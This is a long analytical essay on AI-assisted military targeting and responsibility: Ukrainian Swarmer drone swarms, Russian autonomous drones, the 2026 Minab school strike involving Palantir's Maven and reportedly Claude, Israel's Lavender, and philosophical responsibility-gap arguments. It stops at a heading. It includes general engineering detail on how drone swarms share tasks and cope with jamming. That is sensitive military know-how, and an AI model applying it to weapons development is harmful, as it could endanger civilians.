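The software came from Swarmer, a Ukrainian company. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Day 1,288* reprints much of the newspaper's article, which relies mainly on the company and on an unnamed senior Ukrainian officer. The officer said his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, usually with three drones, and that other units had flown as many as eight together. Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, said 25 had been used together in tests. Ukrainian forces first used the software to lay mines, about a year before the article, and later to attack Russian soldiers, equipment and infrastructure.

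In a common operation, a reconnaissance drone and two drones with small bombs attack a trench. An operator gives them a zone to search and the command to engage. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers, and the drones decide which of them releases its bombs and when. A planner, an operator and a navigator run the mission. The officer said it would take nine people without the software, and Kupriienko explained that each drone no longer needs its own pilot.

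It is unclear when the operator gives the command. According to the article, the drones receive "the command to engage when it is spotted", where "it" is the enemy position. The operator may see the trench on the video and then order the attack, which keeps a human in the loop for the choice of target. Or the operator may give a standing order before the search, and the drones then attack whatever their software classifies as an enemy position. Swarmer said that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger, but this could describe either case, because a standing order is also a human decision.

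The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) makes the first reading more likely. It found that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. That finding was about Russian and Ukrainian drones in general, so some units may have had more advanced drones.

The officer is a user of the technology and presumably wanted it to look good, but he also volunteered two faults. The software made the drones more expensive, and at one stage they exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. He gave no figures for how often the attacks succeeded, how often they hit the wrong target, or how often the group had to reorganise after losing a drone. That last figure would show how much the drones adapt in combat.

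### The record since then

Publicly reported group sizes have not grown. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (August 2026) gave the same figures of three, eight and 25 drones, and described Ukraine as still far from operating hundreds together. The groups may have stayed small, or units may be flying larger ones without disclosing it.

Swarmer (2026) announced in November that its software had supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. The total does not show how many of these involved a group of drones or an attack. An earlier count of more than 10,000, reported in SAN's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, covered two products, only one of which was for managing swarms. The officer's figure of a hundred missions is therefore more informative about group attacks than Swarmer's total.

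The clearest official account from late 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), describes how a battalion called the Da Vinci Wolves uses group control to deliver cargo to troops at the front. An operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes for all the drones and keeps them from colliding. The operator can switch between drones with a click and takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry reports that the battalion's deliveries doubled within a month, but it is promoting the technology and did not give the number of flights or any other changes that might have contributed.

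This is almost the reverse of the trench attack, where people set up the mission and the drones carried out the final stage. An attack could be organised like the deliveries, with software bringing the bombers to the area and a person flying each one for the last few minutes. The crew would then look at the target just before every drop. But one operator can fly only one drone at a time, so the bombers would have to attack in turn or the unit would need more pilots. Either way, the unit would lose some of the benefit of using the software.

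### How a group shares out its tasks

In a swarm, drones share information in flight and change their behaviour as a group. A hundred drones on fixed routes are not a swarm, and Militarnyi calls them a large salvo. Planners can synchronise the routes so well that the attack looks coordinated from the ground, although the drones exchange no messages. In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones, and the coordination came from eighteen months of human planning.

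To adjust their attack, the drones regularly send each other short messages with their position, battery level, remaining bombs and current task. Public accounts do not explain how Swarmer's drones then choose which drone takes a task, but a common method in robotics is an auction. Each bomber calculates a bid, such as the number of seconds it needs to reach the target, with a penalty if its battery is low. The lowest bid wins the task. If one drone sends nothing for, say, ten seconds, the others exclude it and repeat the auction. An engineer can write such a rule in a few lines of code, without reinforcement learning.

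American researchers have worked on the same problem. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes weapons that communicate to decide which bomb will hit which target. Their developers rehearsed this tactic in a simulator containing a digital copy of every weapon. The article also describes a DARPA programme meant to let one person steer 250 drones through a mock city.

If each of *n* drones sends its status separately to every other drone, each round takes *n*(*n* − 1) messages, so the traffic grows much faster than the group. Three drones send 6 messages, eight send 56, 25 send 600 and a hundred send 9,900. Swarmer's network may not work this way, but the arithmetic shows why overloading is a natural problem for a growing group. Engineers can reduce the traffic by having each drone contact only its neighbours, but news of a loss then takes longer to spread, and drones at opposite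 ends of the group may follow different plans for a few seconds.

### What jamming can cut

A jammer can disrupt satellite navigation, the operator's link to the group, or the links between the drones. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says flying without GPS makes its cargo drones invulnerable to electronic warfare. Flying without GPS does protect them against GPS jamming, but they still depend on their radios, which the ministry describes as secure.

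If the drones lose only their link to the operator, they can still coordinate with each other. Someone must decide beforehand whether they will then go home, circle until the link returns, or continue the attack. If they go home, the enemy can stop any attack by jamming the link, but if they continue, nobody can call them off. This setting probably matters more for human control than the order in which the bombers attack, and public accounts of Swarmer do not reveal which option its drones follow.

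Losing the links between drones causes a different problem, because a drone that has stopped transmitting may still be flying. If the first bomber's radio fails, the second takes over its place in the attack, but the first also continues with its original task, so both may reach the same point at the same moment. Engineers can prevent this by making any drone that receives no signal from the group turn back, but this removes an otherwise working bomber from the attack whenever its radio fails.

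### Three drones that become two

Suppose an operator sends a reconnaissance drone and two bombers, A and B, against a trench at the edge of a wood. She has seen soldiers in the trench on the video, and she authorises up to two bombs on it between 2.00 and 2.20 a.m. She also marks a box on the map that the drones may not leave. The box also contains a farmhouse with a truck parked beside it. Bomber A can reach the trench in 80 seconds and B in 110, so A wins the auction and goes first, but machine-gun fire brings it down on the way.

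Bomber B moves up to first place. It approaches from the north to avoid the gun and aims for the middle of the trench instead of the far end. The operator's authorisation covers these changes because B is still attacking the trench she checked, with a weapon she approved, inside the box and within the time limit. She would have had little to add if the software had prompted her for input. The choice of approach depends on a forecast of which one the gunners will miss, like the brigade's guess about the enemy's reserves, and she can't check that forecast any better than the drone can.

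The software might also have B wait until 2.15, when the gunners may have relaxed. This is within the authorisation too, but the delay is risky because the soldiers could surrender in the meantime, or medics could arrive to collect the wounded. Her order would then rest on outdated facts, even though the drone had changed only its timing. She can look again if the link holds. Otherwise the time limit is the only safeguard, and a limit of five minutes would have protected people better than one of twenty.

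Losing a bomb can also undermine the reason for the attack. The operator may have accepted some danger to the farmhouse because two bombs would put the trench out of action. One bomb endangers the farmhouse less, but if it leaves the trench in use, the farmhouse was endangered for nothing. She could have prevented this by ordering the drones not to attack with fewer than two bombs.

Now suppose the software calculates that one bomb will do little to the trench but would destroy the truck, and sends bomber B to the truck. The operator's order allows B to attack first, but she never approved the truck as a target, and nobody has checked whether it belongs to the army or to the farmer. The software might record the change in which bomber attacks first and the change of target as a single reassignment, although she authorised only the first change.

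A practical test is whether the new choice depends on a fact about the target that nobody has checked. Switching to the truck depends on such a fact, but changing the order or the route usually doesn't. The loss of the reconnaissance drone is harder to classify. The bombers could still fly to the trench's last known position, so the target would be nominally the same, but unless they carried their own cameras, nobody would know who was there when the bombs fell.

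The result also depends on how the operator words her order. If she had authorised an attack on "any enemy position in the box", and the software classified the truck as one, the switch would formally comply with her order. The drones would be running the same program, but she would have let them choose the target. The officer's description of a "target zone" could fit either kind of order, so it is hard to say how much Ukrainian operators have delegated.

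### Russian drones

Russia launches hundreds of long-range attack drones at a time, but Militarnyi found no public evidence that the drones redistribute targets among themselves after losses. They generally follow assigned routes. Some may relay radio signals for others, as drones in a true swarm would need to do.

So far, the best-documented use of these relays gives a person more control. On 29 September 2026, Russian forces released footage of a drone hitting a business centre in Kyiv. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) cites Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the Ukrainian president, who said that a second drone circled nearly three kilometres above and relayed the signal. The relays form a mesh network, in which each radio passes data on to others, so that an operator far away can watch the video and steer. Human control up to the last seconds did not protect what was apparently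 a civilian building, but it makes responsibility easier to assign, because a person saw the building and flew the drone into it.

Other Russian drones may need no operator. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that use autonomous guidance, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets by themselves. These designs run on a small computer that costs about $100. She also cites Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who believes Russia is using daytime attacks on Kyiv to calibrate these systems. These reports do not establish that the drones used on 2 December selected their own targets, and nothing in them suggests that the drones worked as a group.

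If the reports are right, a single cheap drone can choose its own target, while three closely coordinated Ukrainian drones may adapt only how they attack. The size of a group and how well it coordinates therefore don't reliably show how much people have delegated to it.

### If the bomb hits the farmhouse

Suppose bomber B had killed the family from the farmhouse. If it hit the house because the operator had authorised attacks anywhere in the box without checking the house, she and the planner would deserve much of the blame. If she had authorised an attack only on the trench and B hit the house anyway, the fault would lie mainly with the people who built and tested the software and the commander who cleared it for use. If the family had run to the trench for shelter after the link failed, investigators would have to ask who set the drones to carry on without an operator, and whether the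 commander knew about the jamming.

With the software, the army uses six fewer people per mission, but some of those people also checked the target, though it may not have been listed as part of their job. When each drone had its own pilot, either bomber pilot could have noticed the farmhouse. Now one operator may be watching three video feeds, and an error by the reconnaissance drone can misdirect both bombers.

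Investigators would need the exact order given, the video and the messages between the drones to establish what happened, including which drone received what before the link failed. A bomber that returns to base can bring its records back, but a one-way attack drone destroys its records when it hits the target. Unless it transmitted them first, there may be no way to tell whether a person or the software chose the building.

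## The strike on the school in Minab, Iran, in 2026

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war on Iran, cruise missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The lists, database entries and messages behind the strike should have survived, whereas a one-way drone can destroy the record of a decision along with its target. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so the public knows about the decision mostly from satellite photographs, testimony to Congress and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. Like the Patriot inquiries, this evidence is about one failure and can't show how common such failures are.

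### The strike and its victims

The provincial governor said the strike happened at 10.45 a.m., an hour into the war. A resident told Amnesty International UK that staff had begun calling parents at around 10, before the authorities closed schools nationwide. Other witnesses said the first explosion came at about 11.20. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that three missiles hit the compound while between 170 and 264 pupils were there. A UN fact-finding mission counted two missiles. Abdollah Karyanipak's two young sons died in the attack, which began while he was waiting for them at the front door.

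Munitions experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, according to Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump nevertheless blamed Iran at first. An Israeli military spokesperson told Human Rights Watch (2026) that the army was "not aware of any" Israeli strikes in the area.

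The reported death toll has fallen over time. Iranian officials first reported at least 175 dead, and state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182. In April the Minab prosecutor gave a final count of 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and an unborn child. The UN mission later reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Airwars has also identified 157 victims by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under, and gives 168 as its upper estimate. The later counts are probably more reliable, because about 40 per cent of the bodies were unidentifiable at first.

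### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces and a major target of the first strikes. The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to trace how the building changed. Between 2013 and 2016, a fence went up between it and the base. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field appeared on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. Information about the school was also publicly available online, where Reuters found its website, with dozens of photographs of the pupils, and an entry in a local business listing.

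The American military kept a different description of the site. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of thousands of possible targets, each with a number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which ran the war, was probably responsible for the entry for this site (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer).

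Sources also disagree about what the entry contained. One told the Post that the entry identified the building as a factory and that the building was an approved target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether officials had confused the two. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry said the DIA's coding marked the building simply as a military target. An Iranian news agency quoted by Airwars says the school's large complex included a workshop for furniture and household appliances. This might explain the word "factory", but no official has said so.

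At least one American analyst had noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool was not connected to the official target database, MIDB, so the note never reached the commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

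Old entries are common in the DIA's data, so under military procedure intelligence officers are supposed to check them against current images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that investigators did not yet know why nobody had done this.

In July, CNN reported that the platform on which officers develop targets contained repeated warnings to verify outdated intelligence again, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Common Dreams cites three of CNN's sources as saying that senior officials received these warnings. The commanders went ahead anyway. Two of the sources in CNN's text, carried by KEYT, attribute this to "expediency", because the commanders were rushing to provide targets at the start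 of the war. Central Command did not respond when The New Arab asked about the report.

If CNN's sources are right, the commanders knew some of their information was old and accepted the risk. That is a more serious failing than overlooking one bad entry among thousands, although it doesn't mean anyone knew the building was a school.

### What Maven does, and where Claude fitted in

The American military planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, a program from the data company Palantir. Maven brings surveillance, sensor, logistics and intelligence data together on one screen, where officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) compares this to ordering a takeaway from an app that suggests what you might like. Maven can propose and rank targets, help work out the fuel and munitions for an attack,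 and help assess the result afterwards. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, it also issued precise coordinates during the planning for Iran.

This is the menu form of sharing a decision, with a human in the loop. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that people would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when, and that the tools could do in seconds work that once took hours or days. A staff can use the time saved to check each target more carefully or to approve more targets in a day.

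Reports differ on how large a role Claude, Anthropic's language model, played. Albergotti reports that Claude scans and summarises relevant documents and passes the results to Maven. The New York Times found that it does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder describes a larger role, reporting that Claude, inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

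The three descriptions may differ less than they seem to, because a summary that describes a building as a naval facility can help make it a target even if the model doesn't select targets. None of these reports shows that Claude handled the file on the school. Anthropic, which declined to comment for the Post's article, was in a legal dispute with the government at the time because it barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. That restriction would not have prevented the strike if a person approved the target, which is the assumption in every account so far.

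### Old data, or too much trust in Maven

The first accounts mostly did not blame the software. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably a common human error. A week later, former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti much the same. They pointed out that the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list built over decades, whereas military AI mostly helps find unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer said he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list.

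Bloomberg's report in September attributed a larger role to Maven. According to EconoTimes's summary, people involved in the military's internal review said that the records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some people at Central Command put too much confidence in such recommendations. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions that had affected their role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

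Both accounts start with the same incorrect database entry and end with human approval, but they differ on what happened in between. The entry alone did not put the school on the target list for 28 February. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven's recommendation helped to put it there. Planners without Maven might well have picked the same building, because they wanted to destroy the naval base and believed the school was part of it.

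The claim about excessive confidence matters more, because it suggests that somebody skipped a check because of Maven's recommendation. If that recommendation rested on the same entry the officers already had, it was a poor reason to skip a check. The officers would have been counting one piece of evidence twice, much as the Patriot command centre did when two batteries of the same type reported the same missile.

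Bloomberg's sources took part in the review and had seen months of its work, so they deserve more weight on this point than the people who spoke in March. But they are anonymous, and some may prefer to blame software, just as some of the earlier sources may have preferred to protect it. The best evidence would be Maven's logs and a record of the checks officers carried out on recommended sites and on sites that people had chosen.

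Albergotti also argues that an AI system would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. This is probably true, but only if someone has set the system to make those checks. According to Bloomberg, the records Maven was using in February still had the wrong label.

The military has made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The CIA's director, George Tenet, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff was "spread thin".

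The Belgrade case supports the view that old data and human assumptions are enough to cause such a disaster. But faster software makes old data more dangerous. Suppose one entry in 500 is badly wrong and reviewers catch none of the errors. A staff that approves 50 targets a day will hit a wrong building about once every ten days, while one that approves 1,000 will hit about two a day.

Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the UN mission concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the school building, and rejected the idea that a strike on the neighbouring base had hit it by accident. This finding can be consistent with both accounts, though it seems at first to contradict them. The leaks also suggest that the missiles went where officers had aimed them, and that the officers were mistaken about what the building was. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe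 that the strike was a war crime, and whether it was one depends partly on what the officers believed about the building.

### What the approving officer could have checked

Nobody has publicly identified the person who approved the target. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, officers nominate targets, legal advisers review them, and a three-star commander usually approves them, though a sensitive target can go higher. Such a commander would have had more time than the Patriot crew that had a minute to decide whether a missile was coming at it, because the school was not moving and the United States and Israel had chosen when to start the war.

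Military reviewers usually examine targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel if something looks odd. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone did so here. The military also has an optional procedure, called target vetting, that checks the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. According to The Decoder, it is unclear whether Central Command used it.

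A current photograph would have helped, but perhaps less than it seems in hindsight. Albergotti writes that reviewers who did not compare such a photograph with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the entry. Reuters found playground markings in images from the months before the strike, which weakens this defence. However, bases have sports fields too, and an analyst who expects to see a naval building may assume a painted pitch belongs to the base. The results of an internet search for schools in Minab would have been harder to misread.

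Such checks would have taken about 333 hours, or a working day for roughly 40 people, if an analyst spent 20 minutes on each of the 1,000 or so first-day targets. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the imagery agency have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands. This suggests that checking the list was mainly a question of priorities, although the calculation leaves out other work and the time needed to get new images, and 20 minutes would be too short for a difficult site.

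The commander could also have left the oldest entries for later. Delay has a military disadvantage, since the enemy can empty a depot or evacuate a headquarters once the first bombs have fallen. But a factory or a storehouse will still be there next week, and waiting would have left time to have the entries checked again. Given warnings like those CNN described, this would have been a reasonable way to start the war without waiting for every entry to be corrected.

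The blame the approving officer deserves depends partly on what he or she knew. An officer who saw only a military label, a set of coordinates and a lawyer's clearance had a duty to get the target right but little sign that anything was wrong. An officer who had been told that the intelligence was years old could have asked for a new check without knowing about the school. A general warning about many entries falls between these cases, because an officer could not tell from it which entries were wrong, and the officer who approved this target may not have received it.

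Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's original Maven project, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Members of Congress asked in March whether a human had verified the target but, according to Air Force Times, got no official explanation. By September, witnesses were telling a congressional hearing that human approval might not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their point applies to Minab even if Maven had little influence on the strike, because the value of human approval depends on how well the target was checked.

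### Earlier choices that narrowed the decision

Before the target reached the approving officer, other people had removed several chances to catch the mistake. The military had let the replacement for its database fall years behind schedule, although the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, had pointed to long-standing problems in 2020. At least two intelligence databases had never been connected to the official one. As a result, an analyst's correct work in 2019 could have no effect on the target list in 2026.

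Staffing was another weakness. Shanahan said that targeting had become a dying career field over two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for such jobs in 2017. The DIA had paid more attention to Iran's missiles, and to China and North Korea, than to Iran's navy. In the weeks before the war, planners added hundreds of locations to the target set, and a person familiar with the process told the Post that the volume could have overwhelmed the DIA analysts at Central Command. By Bloomberg's account, no civilian-harm specialists assessed the site, though they might have asked different questions than the people whose task was to find targets.

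The pace of the campaign made these weaknesses more dangerous. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days and 5,500 by 11 March. A thinly staffed office with an old database might cope with a few strikes a week, because people have time to call each other about a doubtful entry. At hundreds of strikes a day, the office needs either far more reviewers or a rule that delays strikes based on old entries until someone has checked them.

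Senior commanders should bear some of the responsibility, however widely it is shared. They did not build the database or shrink the targeting profession, but if CNN's sources are right, they chose to go ahead despite the warnings. The officials who launched the war controlled its timing. The officer who approved the school as a target may have had less real control over the result than either group.

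### What the Pentagon has not published

The military began with a preliminary inquiry, which CNN's sources described as more surface-level in a report carried by KEYT. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an independent investigation followed in March and interviewed people involved in the strike. On 19 May, Cooper told Congress that this work was coming to an end. He said only that the incident "correlated with a US strike", and he described the school as on an active Revolutionary Guard base, although a wall had separated the two for a decade.

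On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe into the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In a letter on 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a publication date by the 26th. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. The Pentagon had not announced a date by 23 October, and it appears not to have released any findings since.

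A useful report would name the office responsible for the entry and state what the warnings contained, who received them, whether anyone vetted the target, and what Maven displayed when it recommended the site. Two people familiar with the planning told the Post that many targets in the campaign came from Israeli intelligence. Israel says it found no connection between its forces and the strike, but it is unclear from the public record whether Israeli intelligence contributed to this target.

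### More AI to check the targets

Central Command has changed its procedures without waiting for publication. According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, the command worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes to the Maven system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Analysts also use more public information, and the command has tightened the rules for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

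These changes directly address the failure at Minab. A program that compares a naval label with a school's website, a business listing and a recent image could have flagged the mismatch, and it could do this for every target on a long list. Computers are well suited to this work because repetition doesn't make them less accurate, and a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of an analyst's time.

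If the program flags 300 of 1,000 targets on the eve of a war, however, the minutes spent checking each one will add up, and commanders will again have to choose between delaying strikes and going ahead. CNN's sources said that warnings already existed in February and that senior commanders bypassed them. Better flags would therefore help most if a flagged target could not go forward until a named person had resolved the doubt in writing. The published summaries do not mention such a rule.

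Maven also cannot correct the official databases by itself. If an analyst accepts its warning and drops a target but nobody updates the database entry, the next planner who consults it will find the old label. The note from 2019 was lost in much the same way. There are good reasons not to let software rewrite official intelligence unchecked, but people then have to make each correction by hand, and the military was short of people to do that before the war.

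No one has published a test of what share of wrong entries the new Maven catches. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of military AI in Somalia, including Maven's predecessor, had reduced civilian harm. Those early tools were different, so the finding is weak evidence about the new checks. Central Command could test the checks fairly easily by planting known errors in a practice list, including a few schools labeled as military sites, and counting how many the program flags and how many the staff then remove.

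### Lavender and the limits set by commanders

Israel's Lavender program, which helped nominate targets in Gaza, marks people instead of buildings. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure the person was a man. According to the officers, the army had checked a sample by hand and knew that about one identification in ten was wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked.

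The officers also said that in the early weeks of the war, commanders allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and on several occasions allowed strikes on a senior one that were expected to kill more than 100. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that analysts examined each target independently, and that the army weighed the expected civilian harm for each strike.

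If the officers' account is accurate, the killing in Gaza resulted much more from the policy around the program than from the program itself. Commanders knew roughly how often the program was wrong, accepted that error rate and set the number of civilians who could die alongside each target. In the Minab case, nothing published so far suggests that anyone knowingly accepted the deaths of schoolchildren, although some commanders may have knowingly relied on old intelligence.

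The two cases also differ in how a longer review would have helped. A few minutes with a search engine could have shown an officer that the building in Minab was a school. An officer with 20 seconds could remove a woman from Lavender's list but had almost no chance of recognising a man listed by mistake, because finding out whether a man belongs to an armed group may take days and need evidence from outside the program.

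## The argument that nobody can be held responsible

The argument for a responsibility gap starts from deaths that nobody could have foreseen or prevented, but several people could have found out that the building in Minab was a school. Philosophers have mostly applied the argument to weapons that choose their own targets, and it may not work when a person approved the decision.

Suppose a brigade commander has to drive an enemy battalion off a ridge. Her staff has drafted a frontal attack. A planning program proposes a flanking move that none of them has seen before, in which the tanks cross a marsh at night and come out behind the enemy's left. The staff checks that the ground will bear the tanks, there is enough fuel, and the route stays three kilometres from the nearest village. In their war game, the enemy retreats west along the main road. The commander approves the move, and it drives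 the enemy off the ridge, but they retreat south. The two sides run into each other in the village, and twelve villagers die.

The program had ranked the move first partly because, in millions of simulated battles, an enemy hit from that side fell back quickly to the south. Its screen showed the route and the chance of success, but not where the enemy would go.

### Two versions of the argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary machines. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control and answers for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer answers. Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how hard each kind of ground was to cross, uses these records to choose its route, and falls into a hole. The operator never told it to go there, and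 the programmer wrote a sound program that relied on experience the rover gathered on Mars. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a result only if she had enough control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so its maker and its operator can neither predict nor control everything it does.
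3. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for some of what it does.
4. Nobody else had enough control over those acts either.
5. So nobody is fairly responsible for them.

Matthias thinks society can't do without such machines, and he doesn't conclude that people should give them up. He wants people to find a moral and legal way to deal with the gap.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws a stricter conclusion about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks whom we should put on trial:

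1. An army may use a weapon only if it is typically possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers are not responsible if they gave fair warning of the weapon's limits, or if it makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The officer who sent it is not responsible, because orders influence an autonomous weapon's choices but do not determine them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because only something that can suffer can be punished.
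5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to bear the blame themselves. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls his paper the fullest statement of the objection that there would be nobody to punish. Robillard (2017) rejects the argument in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, but notes that it goes further than the usual worries about proliferation or abuse by states because, if sound, it would show that the weapons are wrong in principle.

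### When a person said yes

In the village case, the commander saw the program's plan, her staff examined it, and the tanks would not have moved without her approval. Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve each use of lethal force avoids his problem in the short to medium term, though he expects armies to drop the requirement as combat gets faster. He also thinks a version of the problem arises even when people make the final decision, if they rely crucially on a machine's other decisions. His example is a fighter pilot whose display marks each contact as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the display is wrong.

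The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in much the same position as that pilot, because the symbol on their screen was false. The brigade commander's screen showed nothing false, but she lacked a fact about how the enemy would react, which the program had learned in training. Matthias covers her situation too, arguing that nobody can supervise a machine that has more information than its supervisor, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer in a rural area with no specialist.

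The argument is therefore weaker when applied to the commander. Its defenders cannot claim that she had no control over the move, only that she could not have foreseen the deaths. That puts her in a similar position to any officer who attacks without knowing how the enemy will respond, as officers did long before they had computers.

### Accepting a risk of unknown size

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) replies that commanders control more than the argument assumes. He says a person controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations in which she gave a certain order, and would not happen if she didn't give it. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon controls whether it might bomb anything at all, even though she doesn't control which targets it bombs. Himmelreich thinks this is enough control for her to be responsible for taking the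 risk. He compares her to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. Nobody would excuse the killer on the grounds that he couldn't control which of them died.

The brigade commander likewise controlled whether the attack went ahead, though not where the enemy ran. Himmelreich accepts that, on this reply, the commander is strictly speaking responsible for taking a risk and not for the twelve deaths. A second commander who took the same risk on the same evidence, but whose enemy happened to keep to the main road, would bear the same responsibility. Some people will think this is right, since only luck separates the two commanders, though the villagers' relatives probably won't agree.

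The reply also depends heavily on what the commander knew. The killer knew that someone would die, whereas an attack may or may not harm civilians. Himmelreich thinks the possibility of mistakes is "trivial enough for anyone to foresee", and expects armies to test their systems and tell commanders how often they fail. But suppose the staff put the chance of fighting in a village at 2 per cent, the same as for an ordinary attack, when for this move it was really 20 per cent. The commander knowingly accepted the 2 per cent, but nobody accepted the additional risk. If the developers had warned her that they had never tested the program on moves of this kind, she would have known the 2 per cent was a guess. By giving the same order, she would then have accepted a risk of unknown size, and she would deserve more blame.

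Matthias would object that statistics cannot settle who is responsible. He writes that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, this does not rule out errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. This standard is too high. No surgeon can guarantee a result, but patients rightly blame one who chose a needlessly dangerous operation, and they need the known death rates to make that judgement.

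The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose that people accept responsibility in advance, which they call a moral gambit. Designers and users who know that an autonomous weapon may behave unpredictably agree to answer for whatever it does, and hope that it does only what they intended. The choice has to be informed and voluntary, so the responsibility cannot simply come with an officer's rank. Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit for systems that are not meant to kill, but not for lethal ones, because the person would be gambling with other people's lives.

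They mean weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. If their ban also covered the brigade commander, it would rule out far too much, because the frontal attack her own staff drafted would also risk other people's lives. It wouldn't help to reply that soldiers in a frontal attack still choose whom to shoot, because the tank crews who come out of the marsh do too. Accepting blame in advance also doesn't make a person deserve it. If the commander had agreed to answer for everything, the relatives would know whom to ask, but her agreement wouldn't make a careful decision careless. She may also have had little choice about agreeing, since US Army policy, which Himmelreich quotes, makes commanders responsible for everything their command does or fails to do.

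### Many hands

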